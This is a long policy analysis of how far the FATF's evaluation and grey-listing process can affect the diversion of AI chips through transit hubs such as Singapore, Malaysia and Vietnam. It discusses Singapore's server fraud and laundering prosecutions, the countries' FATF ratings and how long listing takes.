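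In a note added to Recommendation 2 in 2020, the FATF asks countries to set up ways for their agencies to cooperate, and suggests including customs services and import and export control authorities. This could help a customs officer get the financial intelligence unit to find out who owns a company that is buying servers, but the note doesn't specify which exports a country should control.

The older part of Recommendation 1 is more likely to cover chip diversion. It requires countries to assess their money-laundering risks, and no UN list limits which risks count. If a transit hub found that fraud in the server trade was producing large criminal profits, it would have to respond. Evaluators could mark it down under Immediate Outcome 1 if it had missed an obvious risk. But the profits would have to come from a crime under local law.

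### What the June 2025 study did and didn't change

The FATF knows that people evade export controls and has studied how they do it. It began the study after the UN's North Korea experts were disbanded, and the study contains 40 case studies and typologies about evasion by actors linked to Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to the US Treasury. It covers the networks that buy dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and groups their methods under four headings: using intermediaries, hiding a company's real owners, using cryptocurrencies and other new technology, and exploiting shipping. The American allegations about AI chips also involve intermediaries and hidden owners.

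The study does not commit the FATF to enforcing export controls. The FATF wrote that the study's broader treatment of sanctions evasion "is not intended to redefine the requirements of Recommendation 7" and does not endorse national or supranational sanctions. It added in a footnote that this treatment creates no new obligations under any part of the standards. In its announcement, the FATF described national sanctions as "beyond the FATF Standards".

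The FATF's membership probably explains much of this caution, because it includes China and Russia, and neither would willingly endorse American sanctions. China is a full member, and Russia is still a member, although the FATF suspended it in February 2023.

The best argument for a wider reading is the study's working definition of proliferation financing, which includes money for dual-use goods and technologies used "for non-legitimate purposes". The 2010 definition on which it builds mentions breaches of national laws. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Navigating the Convergence of Sanctions Evasion, Export Control Evasion, and Money Laundering* (2025) quotes a warning from the US Bureau of Industry and Security that China seeks advanced chips partly to improve calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons. Under the study's definition, someone who knowingly paid for smuggled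 chips for a weapons laboratory could well be financing proliferation.

That reading seems fair, but it would cover few cases. A Chinese company that trains a chatbot on diverted chips has no obvious link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The definition also isn't binding in evaluations. Evaluators rate countries against the FATF's standards, where the narrow meaning applies, and the FATF's official glossary didn't define proliferation financing when the study came out.

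American regulators ask more of banks than the FATF does. In May 2025 the Bureau published warning signs of chip diversion that banks can look for, such as a data centre whose operator cannot show that it has the power or cooling to run the chips it receives. A Singaporean bank that does a lot of business in dollars may well heed these warning signs. But an FATF evaluator has no basis for lowering Singapore's rating because its banks ignored American guidance.

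### How a false statement can become a laundering case

Recommendation 3 requires countries to make it a crime to launder the proceeds of serious offences, known as predicate offences. The FATF's glossary lists 21 categories of offence that every country must include among these. The list includes fraud, forgery and smuggling, but has no separate category for breaking export controls.

Fraud is the most useful of these for chip cases. The legal argument goes as follows:

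1. A manufacturer asks a buyer who will use the servers, because export rules depend on the answer.
2. The buyer dishonestly names itself as the end user. In many countries that is fraud, whatever the goods are.
3. The servers are then the proceeds of fraud, and so is any profit from reselling them.
4. Someone who acquires or moves those proceeds, knowing or having good reason to believe where they came from, can be guilty of money laundering.

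Under this argument, the servers are proceeds of the fraud even if the money that paid for them was clean. The local court only has to decide whether somebody lied to get the servers and whether others then dealt in them, so it doesn't have to enforce American export law.

The argument also involves banks' duty to report suspicious transactions. A bank that knew a customer had promised to keep its servers, and then saw large payments for their resale, would have good reason to file a report. But most banks won't know what the customer told the manufacturer, and an invoice for computer equipment looks much the same whether or not the end-user statement was true.

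### Where no local law has been broken

The FATF also requires countries to cover the proceeds of crimes committed abroad if the conduct was an offence where it took place and would have been a predicate offence at home. Countries may drop the first condition and apply only the second.

Suppose a trader makes $5 million by illegally exporting restricted servers from the United States and deposits it in a transit country. If that country lets anyone export the same servers without a licence, the $5 million may not count as criminal proceeds there, because the equivalent export would have been legal under its own law. The country hasn't broken Recommendation 3, since the FATF doesn't require it to pass an export-control law matching the American one.

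The FATF's smuggling category doesn't necessarily cover chip diversion, because the FATF lets each country define the offences in each category. A trader who declares the servers accurately to customs and pays any duty may not have committed smuggling under the transit country's law. A domestic permit requirement, like Malaysia's, can make the unlicensed export a local offence, but that offence would still have to be serious enough to count as a predicate offence under the country's money-laundering law.

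Relying on fraud has its own problems. A company that meant to keep its servers and decided a year later to sell them did not lie when it bought them. Deception can also be hard to prove if someone at the seller knew the real destination. American prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro took part in diverting its servers, although a company can still be the victim of its own insiders. Manufacturers also normally get their full price, so in a country where fraud requires a financial loss, a defence lawyer could argue that the manufacturer lost nothing.

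### The Singapore server prosecutions

Singapore's prosecutors are testing the fraud and laundering route in court. They allege lies to server makers and the handling of what those lies obtained. By mid-November 2026, 21 months after the first charges, the case had not reached a verdict.

An anonymous tip-off started the investigation into servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown final destination. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro and possibly contained Nvidia chips. The authorities thought the servers most likely included items subject to American controls.

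Prosecutors have brought the charges in stages:

| Date | People and companies charged | Alleged offences |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Alan Wei, chief executive of the Aperia Group; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; Li Ming, who controlled a firm called Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud by false representation |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer | Fraud |
| July 2026 | Wei, Woon and Lim again | Fraud and money laundering |
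| July 2026 | Li again | Fraud and fraudulent trading |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | False representation |
| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that bought servers from Aperia | 41 charges of consenting to money laundering by those companies |

Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. According to the charges, they falsely told the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Prosecutors say Li falsely told Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and that the firm would keep the servers it bought and lease them to other companies.

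Lim and Woon each face one money-laundering charge over about S$1.2 million received in personal bank accounts, of which about S$1 million was allegedly the benefit of crime.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud. According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia* (2026), the 41 charges against Shi allege that Shi consented to laundering by the two companies. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

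A fraud charge covers whoever deceived the manufacturer. A laundering law adds most here because it can also cover the next buyer, even one who never dealt with the manufacturer. If the court accepts that servers bought at full price can be the benefits of fraud, prosecutors elsewhere could use the same argument against other middlemen. If it doesn't, the charges over the 917 servers would be hard to sustain even if Aperia's managers did lie.

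The police have also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, Chua reports. The total is about US$43 million. If each of the 917 servers cost about US$270,000, roughly the price of a high-end AI server, they would have been worth around US$250 million, nearly six times as much. This comparison is rough because the models and prices aren't public, but it suggests the police have restrained a meaningful sum. Nobody has forfeited the house or the money yet.

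The investigation has since widened. In November 2026 Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had also investigated a former key controller of Megaspeed, the large importer of Nvidia hardware, over possible offences in Singapore. Investigators had also sought information relating to Super Micro. Evidence from suppliers matters a great deal because the prosecution has to prove what a buyer told an American or Taiwanese company, and foreign companies hold many of the records.

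Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that the government would investigate companies using "deceptive or dishonest practices to evade export controls" that applied to them. A company that resold servers without misleading anyone would be harder to charge on that basis.

A conviction would give Singapore a complex money-laundering case to show the FATF's evaluators, who look for such cases under Immediate Outcome 7. Singapore could get the same credit for an equally large case about investment fraud.

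## How the FATF has rated the countries chips pass through

Malaysia and Singapore both did well in their 2025 FATF evaluations, which took place while both governments were looking into restricted servers that may have passed through their territory. Evaluators visited Malaysia in February, the same month Singapore charged three men over servers that had gone on to Malaysia, and visited Singapore in July.

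The main results come from two summaries, the FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) and the FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026):

| | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Report published | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Effectiveness ratings | 6 substantial, 5 moderate | 7 substantial, 4 moderate |
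| International cooperation (IO2) | Moderate | Substantial |
| Company ownership (IO5) | Moderate | Moderate |
| Money-laundering cases (IO7) | Moderate | Moderate |
| Proliferation sanctions (IO11) | Substantial | Moderate |
| Recommendation 7 | Compliant | Largely compliant |
| Recommendations at least largely compliant | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Monitoring afterwards | Regular follow-up | Regular follow-up |

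Regular follow-up is the lightest form of monitoring after an evaluation, and both countries had previously been in the stricter enhanced follow-up. The governor of Malaysia's central bank said the upgrade reflected a whole-of-nation effort, according to The Star's *Upgrade of Malaysia's illicit finance rating reflects whole-of-nation effort, says BNM Governor* (2025). Each country has three years to carry out a list of priority reforms.

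Malaysia has five weak effectiveness ratings and Singapore has four, well short of the nine that can lead to grey-listing. None of these ratings is low. Some rich European countries did worse. In a table of results from the current round, the FATF (2026) lists nine moderate ratings for Belgium and eight for Austria.

### What counts towards the proliferation rating

Singapore's moderate rating on Immediate Outcome 11 is almost entirely about North Korea, not Singapore's record on chips.

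The FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) describes a committee of ministries and agencies that oversees export controls. The committee held 21 extra meetings in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025, and the evaluators considered this kind of coordination a strength. They also listed the movement of dual-use goods among the main proliferation-financing threats. But semiconductors do not appear in the report's key findings or priority reforms. The reforms on proliferation financing concern sanctions checks by cryptocurrency firms and company-formation agents, a better understanding of sanctions evasion, and more contact with offices that register ships for foreign states.

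The report also lists the convictions that the evaluators treated as related to proliferation. Between 2020 and mid-2025, Singapore convicted 22 people and eight companies. None of the 30 convictions concerned chips. Twenty-one concerned luxury goods, food or drinks for North Korea, including wine, perfume, watches and musical instruments, and most of the others concerned fuel or ships. One man was sentenced to five weeks in prison for helping to export strawberry milk.

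Singapore had not prosecuted anyone for breaching the asset freezes that Recommendation 7 requires, so the evaluators looked slightly beyond the Recommendation's subject and used illegal trade with North Korea as evidence of how exposed Singapore was. They thought the sentences for that trade, the longest just over a year, were too light. Even sales of strawberry milk were relevant because the buyers were in North Korea, while a $270,000 AI server on its way to an ordinary Chinese company would not have been.

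One of the convictions resembles the server prosecutions now before Singapore's courts. Tan Wee Beng ran a company that sold sugar and other goods to two North Koreans, but it stopped before Singapore banned all trade with North Korea. A court fined him S$210,000 for falsifying invoices, which he did because he feared his banks would drop him. In the server cases, too, the alleged crime is a false statement, not the export itself. The evaluators counted Tan's conviction as related to proliferation because his customers were North Korean, so a conviction over servers for ordinary Chinese buyers probably wouldn't count.

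The main reason the rating was not higher was that Singapore had frozen funds in only one case, worth S$22.3 million (about US$16.2 million). Given all the convictions and suspicious transaction reports, the FATF thought there were probably other funds to freeze. It also found that supervisors did too few thorough checks and that penalties were low. In one case, Singapore's central bank fined a bank S$200,000 for releasing about S$39,000 to two directors of an oil-trading company on the UN list.

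Singapore's banks and other firms already report more than the FATF's sanctions rule requires. From 2020 to 2024 they filed 1,905 proliferation-related reports, including some about sanctions adopted by individual countries. Only 165 concerned the UN's sanctions on North Korea. Few of the reports led to an investigation. In 2023 and 2024 the financial intelligence unit sent out 34 packages of intelligence on proliferation financing, which started one investigation and supported two others. If banks began to report unusual payments for servers, investigators would still need to follow up on those reports.

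Malaysia got the better rating without freezing any assets. According to Bernama's *Malaysia Has Comprehensive Legal Framework On Proliferation Financing* (2025), the evaluators credited it with detecting several possible cases of sanctions evasion. They also noted that firms struggled to identify who really owned their customers, which makes evasion harder to spot.

Malaysia could get a better rating than Singapore with fewer results because evaluators judge results against risk. The evaluators called Singapore one of the jurisdictions most vulnerable to proliferation financing. Malaysia's own *Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment (PFRA) 2024* rated the country's risk "medium low", partly because trade with North Korea had stopped in 2018. Malaysia's "substantial" rating therefore doesn't show that it would be better than Singapore at stopping chip diversion.

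According to the same assessment, Malaysian firms had reported no customers on the relevant UN lists but had found matches with entities under other countries' sanctions. The assessment also describes a December 2023 case in which the US sanctioned people and companies in Iran, Malaysia, Hong Kong and Indonesia for supporting Iran's drone production. The overall risk stayed at medium low because the FATF's definition leaves out national sanctions, as it does American chip controls.

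Both visits took place before the UN's sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. Malaysia's trade with Iran grew from 1.6 billion ringgit in 2020 to 3.7 billion in 2022, although that was only 0.13% of its total trade. A future evaluation could therefore be harder on Malaysia.

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers both proliferation sanctions and exports of sensitive goods. It provides the legal basis for freezing proliferators' assets, according to *Targeted Financial Sanctions on Proliferation Financing*, a page from the trade ministry, MITI. Since 14 July 2025, exporters have also had to give notice under the Act before shipping certain advanced AI chips, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* explains. The FATF rates how well Malaysia uses the Act to freeze money. The chip rule also came five months after the evaluators'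 visit, so it couldn't have affected the rating.

### Weaknesses that matter more for chips

Other parts of the evaluations cover hidden company owners, complex investigations and help for foreign prosecutors. These parts are more relevant to chip diversion, even though they deal with ordinary crime.

Singapore has a register of companies' owners, but the authorities do little to verify it. A foreign company can also hold a Singapore bank account or buy property there without registering. The FATF rated Singapore only partially compliant on both Recommendations on ownership. The FATF's report describes a fraud that police uncovered in late 2020, in which a syndicate used more than 3,000 Singaporean shell companies to receive over US$107 million from victims abroad. A chip trader would need only a few such companies. One of Singapore's priority reforms is to make the register more accurate,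 which should help anyone trying to find out who is really buying a server.

Singapore's police opened 11,189 money-laundering investigations in five years. Of these, 82% began with complaints from victims, mostly of online scams, and many concerned people who had let criminals use their bank accounts. Only 49 were about trade-based laundering, in which criminals disguise money as payment for goods. Over the same period, Singapore prosecuted 12 professional intermediaries, such as lawyers and company-formation agents, and 25 nominee directors, who lend their names to companies that other people control. It had added only one prosecutor's post since 2016, while investigations had risen about fourfold.

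The FATF wants Singapore to pursue more complex, high-value cases and to go after local directors and intermediaries who help launderers. A large prosecution over servers fits that request well. Since February 2024, Singapore's law has also let prosecutors convict someone who was merely rash or negligent about helping a criminal, which could help against a middleman who avoided asking where the servers came from. The evaluators thought it was too early to judge the effect of this change.

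Malaysia has similar trouble getting cases to court. According to the FATF, the investigation into 1MDB, a state fund from which officials and their associates stole billions of dollars, showed that Malaysia could handle a complicated case but left its agencies with less capacity for others. The FATF also wants Malaysia to understand trade-based laundering better and to use formal legal help from other countries more. American prosecutors would probably welcome more cooperation, since evidence about diverted servers is often spread across several countries.

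These reforms are the FATF's most promising way to affect chip diversion in either country. But the pressure to carry them out is mild, because neither country faces a listing if progress is slow.

### Vietnam and the other hubs

Vietnam has been on the grey list since June 2023, so its government has faced pressure. The ten-item action plan it agreed to that month requires it, among other things, to supervise banks according to risk, regulate cryptocurrencies, improve its records of who owns companies and bring more money-laundering cases. The item most relevant to chip diversion requires it to monitor whether banks and other businesses follow the proliferation sanctions, and to get its agencies to cooperate to prevent evasion.

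None of the ten items concerns export controls, so Vietnam could complete its plan, as the UAE did, without tightening them. Listed countries sometimes have to act on goods that cross their borders, but these tend to be goods that people can easily use to move value. Lebanon's plan, for example, covers precious metals and stones as well as currency, according to the FATF.

The FATF is unhappy with Vietnam and fairly content with Malaysia and Singapore. These ratings don't seem to track chip diversion, since Vietnam doesn't look like the worst of the three on the public evidence. The shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth $13.4 million altogether, while the 917 servers in the latest Singapore charges may have been worth around $250 million. But this comparison makes Vietnam look better than it should. The Singapore case is public because Singapore's police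 investigated it, and a country with weaker police would find fewer diverted servers even if as many passed through.

Ratings for the other hubs are mostly too old to be useful. By late May 2026, the FATF had published results from the current round for only seven countries, and Malaysia and Singapore were the only chip hubs among them. The last full reports on Thailand (2017), Hong Kong (2019) and Taiwan (2019) came out years before the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. India's report is from 2024. India, Hong Kong and Taiwan went into regular follow-up, while Thailand went into enhanced follow-up. The current round runs on a six-year cycle, so newer ratings should arrive over the next few years.

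### A blind spot or a separate problem

A critic could take these ratings as evidence that the FATF overlooks chip smuggling. Its evaluators described Malaysia as a transit hub for smuggled drugs, wildlife, weapons and migrants, so they do consider smuggling. Yet Malaysia received the top rating on Recommendation 7 when American officials were worried about chips passing through it. The make-up of the teams may also discourage scrutiny. One of Singapore's six assessors came from China's central bank. That is normal in peer review, but such a team would be unlikely to criticise a country for letting chips reach China, even if the rules allowed it.

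Malaysian and Singaporean officials could fairly reply that their financial controls work and that chip diversion is a separate problem. Malaysia takes a neutral position on unilateral sanctions, as The Vibes' *Malaysia joins forces with US and Singapore on addressing trade* reported while the trade ministry was investigating an alleged chip shipment. That policy choice is weak evidence of whether Malaysian banks know their customers.

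Officials who decide to help also have tools that don't require better FATF ratings. One Malaysian official told The Straits Times that companies evading American controls had usually falsified customs or income declarations as well, so Malaysia could pursue them for that. "As long as we cripple the operations, Washington will be happy," the official said. Singapore's customs service issued a circular in April 2025 on what it expected of companies dealing in advanced chips, as attention to foreign export controls grew, according to Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies*.

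The officials have the stronger argument. Singapore built its server case with police whose skill the FATF praised, and Malaysia introduced its chip rule when its financial controls were already good enough for regular follow-up. Both had lacked a reason to treat the re-export of American chips as their own problem. But calling their controls "sound" is too generous, because Singapore's company register is unverified and Malaysia has too few convictions.

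The threat of grey-listing is strongest for countries with poor ratings, but the hubs in the largest known chip diversion cases have good ones. To put real pressure on Singapore or Malaysia, the FATF would have to find serious faults in systems it has just approved.

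## How long evaluation, listing and removal take

The FATF plans to evaluate each country about once every six years, so it may not evaluate Malaysia or Singapore again until the early 2030s. Even if either country became a much bigger route for diverted chips this month, the ordinary process would probably not put it on the grey list before 2033.

Much of the delay comes from giving governments time to answer criticism and fix faults. That makes sense for courts and company registers, which take years to reform, but a chip trader can set up a company, buy servers and close the company in far less time.

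### From the first paperwork to a published report

The FATF (2024) set out the stages in its procedures for mutual evaluations. It amended them again in June 2026, so some details may have changed. For an FATF member that does badly and ends up on the grey list, the main stages are:

| Stage | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Preparation, from agreeing a timetable to the end of the visit | About 11 months |
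| The evaluators' visit itself (included above) | 13 to 16 working days |
| End of the visit to the plenary, the FATF's full meeting | At least 29 weeks |
| Plenary to publication of the report | Usually within 6 weeks |
| Observation period, counted from the plenary | Usually 12 months |
| End of the observation period to listing | About 4 months, until the next plenary |
| Listing to completion of the action plan | Depends on the country |
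| Final check to removal | Until the next plenary |

The FATF publishes the report during the observation period, so publication adds no time. The shortest normal route from agreeing a timetable to a listing therefore takes about 34 months: 18 to the first plenary, 12 of observation and about four more to the listing.

The country sends information about its laws and risks seven months before the visit, and evidence of how well the laws work four months before. After the visit, the evaluators take about five weeks to write a first draft. The government has four weeks to reply, and the evaluators have another four to revise. The government and outside reviewers then comment on the second draft, and the government and evaluators meet to settle their disagreements at least nine weeks before the plenary. The FATF allowed 27 weeks for all this in its previous round of evaluations.

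Nothing that happens after the visit can change the ratings. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body for much of Europe, also allows 29 weeks. Under its rules, evaluators count only laws in force and results the authorities have achieved by the end of the visit. The report would not cover a diversion trade that started a week later. Even a country listed at the first opportunity would join the grey list about 23 months after the visit.

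Recent evaluations have kept fairly close to this timetable. Evaluators visited Malaysia in February 2025, and the FATF adopted their report that October (FATF 2025). They visited Singapore in July 2025, and the FATF adopted the report the following February but didn't publish it until May (FATF 2026). They visited the United States in March, and the FATF completed the report the same year (FATF 2026).

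### Six years between evaluations, three to make changes

The current round of evaluations, the fifth, began in 2024. It is meant to take six years, while earlier rounds took ten on average, according to the FATF (2022). To set the order, the FATF looks first at how long ago it last evaluated each country, ideally leaving between five and 11 years between evaluations. It also considers risk and the size of the country's economy and financial sector, and a country can volunteer to go early.

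Each report now comes with a dated list of the most important reforms, called a Key Recommended Actions roadmap. It normally lists at most two or three actions for each area where the country's effectiveness is weak. The FATF's president sends it to the responsible minister, which makes it harder for a government to leave the matter to junior officials. Countries generally have three years to complete the actions, according to the FATF (2022).

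A government that misses the deadline can face a visit from a senior FATF delegation, then a public statement that it doesn't meet the standards, and finally a discussion of whether to suspend its membership. These steps are separate from grey-listing. The three years end around late 2028 for Malaysia and in early 2029 for Singapore. Both countries are in regular follow-up, so they will mostly report on their own progress. The roadmaps create some pressure between evaluations, but they cover faults that evaluators found in 2025, which would not include a new chip route.

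### Which countries face listing

Countries with the worst results go to the International Co-operation Review Group, which manages the grey list for the FATF. Countries with less serious problems go into enhanced follow-up, where other members' experts check their progress. Meeting any one condition in a column is enough:

| Ratings | Enhanced follow-up | Review group |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 5 partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | 15 partially compliant or non-compliant |
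| Six core Recommendations | 1 partially compliant | 3 partially compliant or non-compliant |
| Eleven Immediate Outcomes | 6 moderate, or 1 low | 9 moderate or low, with at least 2 low; or 6 low |

Malaysia has five moderate ratings, so one more would have put it in enhanced follow-up.

In October 2024, the FATF changed its criteria to give priority to high-income countries with more than two banks and to countries above the $10 billion threshold. It also gives priority to its own members (FATF 2024). Smaller countries wait in a pool, although the FATF can take one out if members raise concerns.

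The least developed countries get special treatment even when they are above the $10 billion line. The FATF announced that it would not give them priority unless it agreed that they posed a significant risk. Its procedures are stricter, and keep such a country out of active review only if the review group agrees that it does not pose a significant risk. A country that does come under review normally gets two years of observation instead of one. The FATF expected the changes to halve the number of countries with limited resources that it lists in this round. That could leave the FATF more time for richer places, including trading hubs.

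### From report to listing

The gap between a bad report and a listing has been very regular. The dates below are from the FATF's June 2026 statement on the grey list, except Algeria's, which the FATF gave when it listed the country:

| Country | Report adopted | Listed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | May 2023 | October 2024 | 17 months |
| Papua New Guinea | September 2024 | February 2026 | 17 months |
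| Bosnia and Herzegovina | December 2024 | June 2026 | 18 months |
| Iraq | November 2024 | June 2026 | 19 months |
| Kuwait | June 2024 | February 2026 | 20 months |

The median time from report to listing is 18 months. An FATF member could be listed after 16, because its observation period starts as soon as the plenary adopts the report. None of these five countries is a member in its own right, so for them the period starts when the FATF approves the roadmap, usually at its next plenary. Iraq's report, for example, dates from November 2024. Its year of observation ran from the FATF's next plenary, in February 2025, to February 2026, and the FATF listed it in June 2026.

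The other four dates fit the same pattern, so FATF seems to have listed each country at the first meeting the timetable allowed. Governments that fail to fix the problems evidently can't expect much extra time. The UAE took longer, but its observation period fell during the pandemic.

### From listing to removal

Removal times vary much more. These are the six countries that left the grey list in June and October 2026:

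| Country | Listed | Removed | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | October 2024 | June 2026 | 20 months |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 months |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 months |
| Namibia | February 2024 | June 2026 | 28 months |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 36 months |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 48 months |

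The median is 28 months, and the fastest of these six countries took 20. In theory, a country could leave after about eight months if it finished its action plan by the next plenary and passed the final check by the one after. The FATF credited Algeria and Namibia with completing their plans within the agreed time.

The final check is a visit by at least five reviewers, normally lasting two days, to confirm that the reforms are working and that ministers intend to keep them. In June the FATF judged that four countries were ready for this visit, and it removed them from the list in October. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit told American banks about the removals the same day, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

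The median of 28 months is probably too optimistic for a newly listed country, because it leaves out countries that are still on the list. Haiti has been listed since June 2021. Vietnam was listed in June 2023 and had been there for 40 months by the October 2026 meeting. The deadlines for all ten items in Vietnam's plan had passed in May 2025, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026).

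Vietnam is therefore the one chip hub where the FATF could act soon. When a listed country has made too little progress, the FATF's procedures allow it to issue a separate public statement calling on members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence. Countermeasures can follow if that fails. If the FATF decides in February 2027 that Vietnam has made too little progress, such a statement would be the obvious next step, and it would make payments to Vietnam slower and more expensive.

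### If a hub began diverting chips now

Suppose a large new diversion trade begins in December 2026 and does so much damage to a country's ratings that its next evaluation sends it to the review group. That is a generous assumption, since chip diversion alone would barely affect the ratings. The earliest likely dates are:

| Step | Malaysia | Singapore | An FATF member visited in early 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
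| Last report adopted | October 2025 | February 2026 | Some years ago |
| Next report adopted | October 2031 | February 2032 | October 2027 |
| Observation period ends | October 2032 | February 2033 | October 2028 |
| Earliest listing | February 2033 | June 2033 | February 2029 |
| Wait from December 2026 | 74 months | 78 months | 26 months |

The dates for Malaysia and Singapore assume that the next evaluations come exactly six years after the last ones. If the FATF used the five-year minimum, each listing could come a year earlier, but delays are at least as likely. If Malaysia were listed in February 2033 and stayed on the list for the median 28 months, it would leave in mid-2035.

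Thailand should be evaluated sooner because its last full report is from 2017. If its regional body also keeps to a maximum gap of 11 years between reports, the next one is due by 2028 and a listing could follow by about 2030. Hong Kong and Taiwan, last evaluated in 2019, could wait a couple of years longer.

The alleged chip schemes were much quicker than the listing process. The one before Singapore's courts is said to have lasted about 15 months, and nearly five schemes of that length could run one after another before Malaysia could be listed. The sales in the Super Micro case spanned two years. Even the hub that assessors visit in early 2027 would be listed only after most such schemes had ended.

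The hardware also changes quickly. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release new AI chips every year instead of every two years. At that pace, about six more generations would appear before February 2033. By then, a chip diverted today would be well out of date, its buyer would have had years of use from it, and listing the transit country would not recover it.

This comparison is a little unfair to the FATF, which tries to change how a country enforces its laws over many years. The ports, data centres and free-trade rules that attract traders remain when individual traders leave. C4ADS found shipments passing through the same three countries from 2023 to 2025, so a government that became stricter in 2033 might still have plenty of diversion to stop. But the grey list can't be a response to any particular scheme, and if the next few years matter most for AI, much of its effect would come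 too late.

### Whether governments act before they are listed

A defender of the grey list could say that these dates don't show when the pressure starts, because governments begin to reform long before a listing. There is good evidence that some governments act early. Banks and investors may also react early, which adds to the pressure.

Kuwait made "significant progress on the vast majority" of its recommended actions, according to the FATF, between its evaluation report in June 2024 and its listing 20 months later. It adopted a new national strategy, improved its sanctions rules and supervised banks and other businesses more closely. Only three tasks remained when the FATF listed it. Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina also made progress during observation, but the FATF still gave each of them nine tasks. Countries that fix everything during the observation year are never listed, so a table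 of listings leaves out the cases where the threat of listing worked best.

Some governments act before the evaluators arrive. In November 2024 Australia's parliament extended its money-laundering law to lawyers, accountants and estate agents, ahead of an evaluation due in 2026–27. Officials had warned that the country risked grey-listing if it did nothing. But Australia had put off this reform since about 2007, and had not acted when evaluators criticised the gap in 2015. The UAE passed a new money-laundering law in 2025, a year before evaluators were next due to visit. Singapore's tougher laundering offence took effect 17 months before its evaluation visit, although the timing alone doesn't show that the evaluation was the reason.

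Evaluators count only laws in force by the end of their visit, so a government has a strong reason to finish its reforms just before they come and much less reason to hurry just after they leave. Evaluators have finished their latest visits to Malaysia and Singapore, and both countries expect the next one in about 2031. Each will hold at least one general election before then, so the ministers who would bear the burden of tightening controls now may not be in office when the evaluators return.

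Early pressure of this kind also depends on governments knowing what evaluators will look for. Evaluators told Australia in 2015 exactly which professions its law left out. No evaluator has told Malaysia or Singapore that weak controls on AI chips could lower a rating, so the prospect of an FATF evaluation gives neither government a reason to tighten them early.

### Listing a country outside the cycle

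The FATF doesn't always have to wait for an evaluation. Any delegation from the FATF or one of its regional bodies can nominate a country for review if it has direct and specific knowledge of a serious problem. The problem can be important gaps in the country's laws, backsliding since the last evaluation, a consistent failure to give other countries adequate help, or a large risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or proliferation financing.

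In chip diversion cases, the failure to help looks like the most usable ground. If a hub repeatedly refused to provide bank records in laundering cases over diverted servers, the United States could present those refusals as evidence. Refusing to help in a case that involved only export controls would be a weaker basis, because the help has to concern subjects the FATF covers.

A nomination can lead to listing much faster than the ordinary process. The nominating delegation has to submit it in writing at least a month before the review group meets, with supporting material such as concrete cases. There is no observation period. If a government nominated a hub in early January 2027 and the February plenary accepted the nomination, reviewers could report to the June meeting and the FATF could list the country then, about five months after the nomination.

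A nomination would also be much easier to block. A country that fails an evaluation goes to the review group because of its ratings, but a nominated country goes there only if the plenary agrees. The FATF decides by consensus, and if its members can't agree, the country's status stays the same. A few determined opponents could therefore keep a nominated country out of review. All five listings in the earlier table followed an ordinary evaluation.

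The FATF can also speed up its work on a subject when its members agree that it is urgent. In October 2026 it decided to review places with a lot of cryptocurrency business without waiting for their next full evaluations. 品傳媒 reports that the first results are due in June 2027, eight months after the decision, and a second set in October, although the FATF has not yet named the places. The reviews will check compliance with existing FATF standards on cryptocurrency, but the FATF has no standard on export controls.

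## What has made transit countries tighten chip controls so far

The visible pressure on transit countries that have tightened chip controls has come mostly from the United States, which can cut off their supply of chips, and partly from concern about their reputations. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips less than four months after news broke that the United States had asked it to watch shipments more closely. By comparison, the FATF's ordinary process takes about 34 months from arranging an evaluation to listing a country.

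### Malaysia's permit and its seizures

The American request became public in March 2025. Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, confirmed that it came directly from Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. The US wanted to be sure that Nvidia's chips went into Malaysian data centres and stayed there. Zafrul formed a task force with the digital minister to oversee the industry more closely.

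The pressure grew in early July. The press reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to stop China from getting Nvidia processors through Malaysia and Thailand, which alarmed data-centre executives in Bangkok, according to a Bangkok Post article on Magzter. A few days later President Trump threatened Malaysia with a 25% tariff.

Malaysia introduced its permit the following week, on 14 July. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) says the measure closes regulatory gaps. It also tells companies to meet their international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses", which are penalties a foreign government imposes on firms for dealing with those it has sanctioned. The draft rule and the tariff threat came too late to have started work on the permit, but they may well have sped it up.

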